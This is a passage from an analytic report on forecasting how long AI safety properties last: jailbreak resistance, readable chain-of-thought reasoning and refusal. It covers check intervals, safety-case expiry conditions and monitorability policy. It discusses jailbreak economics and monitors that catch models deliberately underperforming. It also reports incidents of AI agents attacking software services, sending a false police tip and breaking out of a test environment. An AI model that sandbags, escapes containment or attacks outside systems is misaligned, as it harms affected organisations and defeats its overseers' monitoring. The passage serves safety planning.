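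The pessimistic case depends more on what happens after a jailbreak is found than on how hard it is to find. If one expert spends seven hours finding it and 1,000 people use it, that is about 25 seconds of work per user. Anthropic's draft severity scale accounts for this by grading a jailbreak partly on how many tasks it works on, how little skill it takes to use and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A technique that only its discoverer knows scores low on ease of access, and publishing it raises that score to the maximum without any change in the model. Attackers can also switch to the weakest model, so a $14,000 barrier around one model does little to stop someone who can get equivalent help from another for $58.

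I think the optimistic case is stronger for casual misuse of well-defended hosted models, and the pessimistic case is stronger for determined attackers and for anything a downloadable model can do. A company can reasonably plan on ordinary refusal lasting through its next few releases, because it controls training and can test each model before release. It should not plan on jailbreak resistance lasting for any fixed number of months. To plan for jailbreaks, it needs to estimate how much effort attackers will make, how quickly they will share a jailbreak that works, and how long its staff will take to notice and repair the damage.

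## Combining the estimates and setting review dates

A company that lets an AI agent work on company systems may rely on all three regularities at once. It expects to predict roughly what the agent can do, read the agent's reasoning, and have the agent refuse harmful requests. Even if the company has a separate estimate of how long each regularity will last, it still has to work out how long the whole plan will work and when to check it again.

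### Plans that rely on several regularities

Suppose each of the three has a 50% chance of lasting two years. The chance that all three do depends heavily on how they are related.

| Relation between the three | Chance that all three last two years |
|---|---|
| They stand or fall together | 50% |
| They share a cause of failure | 26% |
| They are independent | 12.5% |
| Continued scaling makes reasoning harder to monitor | 7.5% |

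In the second row, there is a 50% chance that fierce competition will lead developers to neglect safety work. Each regularity has a 20% chance of lasting if that happens and an 80% chance if it doesn't.

The last row assumes that readable reasoning has a 30% chance of lasting if smooth improvement continues and a 70% chance if it stops, and that refusal is independent of both. These figures are illustrative, but the lower chance under continued improvement fits the finding by Pachocki's team that better base models can do more without writing out their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles further evidence of this link.

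Dependence between regularities matters less when each one is likely to last. If each of three regularities has a 90% chance of lasting, the chance that all three last is between 70% and 90%, however they are related. If each has a 50% chance, the chance that all three last is between zero and 50%.

A backup is less useful if it tends to fail at the same time as the safeguard it backs up. Suppose a company can manage with either readable reasoning or monitoring of actions, and each has a 50% chance of staying effective. The chance that at least one stays effective is 75% if they are independent, but only 50% if they always fail together. The AI Security Institute's finding that both were weakening is therefore bad news for anyone relying on one as a backup for the other.

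### How often to check

Under Gott's rule, a regularity of age t has an s/(t + s) chance of ending within a further time s. A planner can choose the largest acceptable chance, p, that it ends before the next check. Solving for s gives the longest interval between checks:

s = t × p/(1 − p).

| Age of the regularity | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 days | 10 days | 3 weeks |
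| 2 years | 1 week | 5.5 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 7 years | 4 weeks | 19 weeks | 9 months |

The 5% applies to each interval, not to each year. A company that follows the 5% column from age two would check about eight times in the first year, and the regularity would still have a 33% chance of ending during that year. Checking limits how long the company relies on a regularity after it has failed, here to about eight weeks, provided the check can detect the failure, but it doesn't make the regularity last longer.

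Better information about the hazard changes the interval. With the earlier record of three failures in 20 years of comparable experience, the interval lengthens from 5.5 weeks to 20. If stronger training pressure then triples the hazard, the interval falls to just under seven weeks.

Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable between June and November 2026, about two and a half months apart. A company that checked a two-year-old regularity only at each release would accept about a 9% chance that it ends between checks. But most of the causes that could make reasoning unreadable take effect when a developer trains a new model. Testing the same model twice adds little, and a result from last week is no evidence about a model released today. It makes more sense to test every new model before release and to use the formula as a backstop for things that can change between releases, such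 as the discovery of a jailbreak.

The formula is unnecessary when somebody can measure the regularity each time it might change, because knowing the regularity's age then doesn't improve the forecast. For example, if a monitor catches 95% of misbehaviour and each new model lowers that rate by three percentage points, the rate will reach 80% after five more models, or in about a year at Anthropic's recent pace.

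Measurements can give false alarms too. In one of OpenAI's tests, a monitor has to notice when a model deliberately does badly. Late in a large training run, the monitor seemed to get worse at this. Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped doing badly on purpose, so the test was counting ordinary wrong answers as sabotage that the monitor had missed.

OpenAI changed its method to prevent this. It runs each problem 30 times with a prompt meant to bring out the behaviour and 30 times without. It now uses 60% of the runs to decide which problems show a real effect and the other 40% to score the monitor. If fewer than 10% of the problems qualify, it reports no score. Without a rule like this, noise could have led someone to announce that a regularity had ended.

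### Weighing unequal costs

The right interval also depends on what a check costs and how much harm an unnoticed failure would do. Suppose a check costs c, and each week of relying on a failed regularity costs L. If the interval s is short compared with the age t, the chance of a failure before the next check is about s/t, and the failure goes unnoticed for s/2 on average. The total cost per week is therefore about

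c/s + Ls/(2t),

which is lowest when s = √(2ct/L).

For a two-year-old regularity, if each check costs $50,000 and an unnoticed failure costs $100,000 a week, the best interval between checks is about ten weeks. If an unnoticed failure costs $1 million a week, the best interval is about three weeks, so ten times the harm justifies checking only about three times as often. But nobody can credibly estimate the weekly cost of a catastrophe, so for the gravest risks a developer would do better to choose p first and then pay for the checks it requires.

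A similar comparison shows when to prepare a replacement. If a second monitoring system costs $2 million and would prevent a loss of $40 million, it is worth building whenever the chance of needing it is above 5%. Gott's rule gave readable reasoning a 47% chance of ending within two years. An error of 30 points in either direction would not change the decision, so there is no need to debate which formula is best here.

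### Expiry conditions in safety cases

A safety case that is true when written can later become false. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) includes the argument from inability, which fails once a new model can cause a catastrophe. An argument based on monitoring fails once the monitor misses too much. An expiry condition is a statement, made in advance, of which results or events would invalidate the case and what the developer will do then.

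The table gives an example for an imaginary company whose safety case requires a monitor to catch at least 80% of an agent's misbehaviour.

| Part of the condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Test | A named monitor, 400 secret test cases and a false-alarm rate of 2% |
| Limit | The case expires if the monitor catches less than 89% |
| Events | It also expires if the company adopts a new model, changes the architecture or trains on the reasoning text |
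| Latest date | It expires 12 weeks after the last test in any event |
| Consequence | The agent needs human approval for every change to code until the company has written a new case |

The limit is above 80% to allow for a possible five-point drop in the next model and a margin of error of about 3.5 points in a result based on 400 cases. Without the last row, the company would know that its case had expired but could carry on as before.

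OpenAI has proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This works like an expiry condition triggered by events, because the developer must make the safety argument again for each run. OpenAI's pledge about Astra is vaguer. The Stack, a technology news site, reported it as a promise not to accept further degradation of monitoring, but the full pledge applies only "beyond a limit". OpenAI did not state the limit, so outsiders can't tell how close the company is to it. The pledge also allows an exception if OpenAI finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

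Korbak and colleagues argued that some training on the reasoning text might make models much safer and only slightly harder to monitor. A firm commitment to preserve the text in its present form would rule out that training. An expiry condition is more flexible because it requires a new safety argument but leaves the training method open.

### Scoring the forecasts

The squared score used earlier for readable reasoning is called the Brier score. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better on both, and a forecaster gets the best average score on either one by giving their honest probability.

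Suppose three people forecast whether a regularity will end within a year.

| Forecast chance of an end | Brier score if it ends | Brier score if it lasts | Logarithmic score if it ends | Logarithmic score if it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If the true chance that a regularity will end is 10%, a forecaster who says 1% does 9% worse on average than one who says 10% on the Brier score, and 44% worse on the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score suits safety planning better because mistaking a 10% risk for a 1% risk can be a serious error. It also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says there is no chance of an end that then happens.

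A single outcome is weak evidence of who forecasts better. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the person who says 10% would take about 21 independent forecasts like these. With three regularities, two-year forecasts would supply that many in 14 years. Quarterly forecasts would supply them in under two years, though the results for successive quarters would not be fully independent.

### Tracking monitorability

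Scores and expiry conditions both require somebody to keep measuring the same thing. In a brief that is also called *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, recommended four norms:

- Developers should create standard tests of monitorability, run them on their models and publish the results where appropriate.
- All else equal, they should not train reasoning to "look nice".
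- All else equal, they should prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long calculations, until researchers can learn as much by studying a model's internal activity.
- They should use monitorability scores when they choose algorithms, data and architectures.

The Forum did not recommend that developers publish the reasoning, since public scrutiny could push them to sanitise it. It also set no minimum score, and it accepted that other considerations might override its advice. Such considerations are common in practice, and the commercial appeal of recurrent depth is one example.

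Korbak and colleagues also asked developers to publish monitorability results, and suggested going back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training. OpenAI now publishes such results. Guan and colleagues committed the company to reporting monitorability in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models, and added results for four earlier models, going back to o3, which gives forecasters a series to work with. But the commitment holds only "as long as CoT monitorability remains an important layer" in the company's safety strategy. If monitoring failed and OpenAI relied on other safety measures instead, it could stop publishing when outsiders most needed to know how far monitorability had fallen.

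OpenAI has meanwhile come to depend more on monitoring. Its August 2026 *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* included expanded chain-of-thought monitoring among the new safeguards. OpenAI then applied misalignment monitoring to every external use of Astra that involves tools, although this used significant compute and Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

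draganover wants every leading developer to publish how its base models' perplexity relates to the length of task they can do without writing, as OpenAI already does. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants the first shared check to cover monitorability but has not set the threshold. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. An auditor could confirm that a developer runs its tests on schedule and acts on the results, which nobody outside the company can do now.

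Others want more than voluntary measures. In *Suspicious Minds*, an essay in the legal publication Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argued that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not make AI more capable if that makes it harder to scrutinize. They pointed to the attack on Hugging Face and several other incidents in 2026. OpenAI's agents also attacked the software service RubyGems in May, which independent researchers discovered months later. Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies.

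These incidents strengthen the case for a legal duty. The organisations that were attacked had no say in how monitorable the agents were, and a developer under competitive pressure can drop a voluntary norm. Deciding what the law should require is difficult because nobody has established how much monitorability is enough. A duty to test, publish the results and keep records would be easier to write today than a duty to reach a particular score.

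Existing laws leave room for such a duty. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, pointed out that American state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what evidence they must keep. The Stack noted that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, though a log of reasoning that nobody can understand might satisfy that rule. Forecasters also need records. If an attack in May comes to light months later, only the records can show whether the monitoring had already failed by May.

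### Forecasts that change their outcomes

A forecast that models' reasoning will stop being readable may lead developers to protect its readability. They could avoid training on the reasoning text, or add a training stage like the one Anwar and colleagues used to restore monitorability in models that had lost some of it. If the reasoning then stays readable, the forecast will look wrong even though it helped.

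Forecasting that a regularity will end can also help to end it. A developer who expects readable reasoning to disappear within a year has less reason to preserve it by giving up a more efficient architecture. When news of Astra's recurrent depth broke, Pachocki responded within hours because he feared that confused reporting would set off "a race into unmonitorability". He has not hidden the decline in monitorability, though, and told reporters that OpenAI was discussing "potential concrete standards" with outside organisations, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

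Joshua Achiam of OpenAI and Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation disagreed about how to act on such a forecast. Achiam argued that the chain of thought was too brittle for the industry to coordinate its safety efforts around. Shavit replied that even if a tool will eventually fail, that is no reason to break it early if it is still useful and nothing can replace it. Shavit's argument is the better guide to what developers should do now, but Achiam's is a good reason to start work on a replacement.

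A forecaster can sometimes allow for the effect of publishing. Suppose readable reasoning has a 60% chance of ending within two years if developers do nothing and a 30% chance if they act, and that the probability of their acting equals whatever forecast they read. Publishing 60% would make the true chance 42%. The only forecast that remains correct after publication is the x that satisfies

x = 0.6 − 0.3x,

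which is 46%.

Nobody knows how developers will respond, so it is usually better to publish the 60% and the 30% separately, each with its condition. Developers can then see what acting would achieve, which a single 46% doesn't show. Separate forecasts also make scoring fairer. If developers act and the reasoning stays readable, only the 30% forecast is scored, and the 60% warning doesn't count as a mistake.
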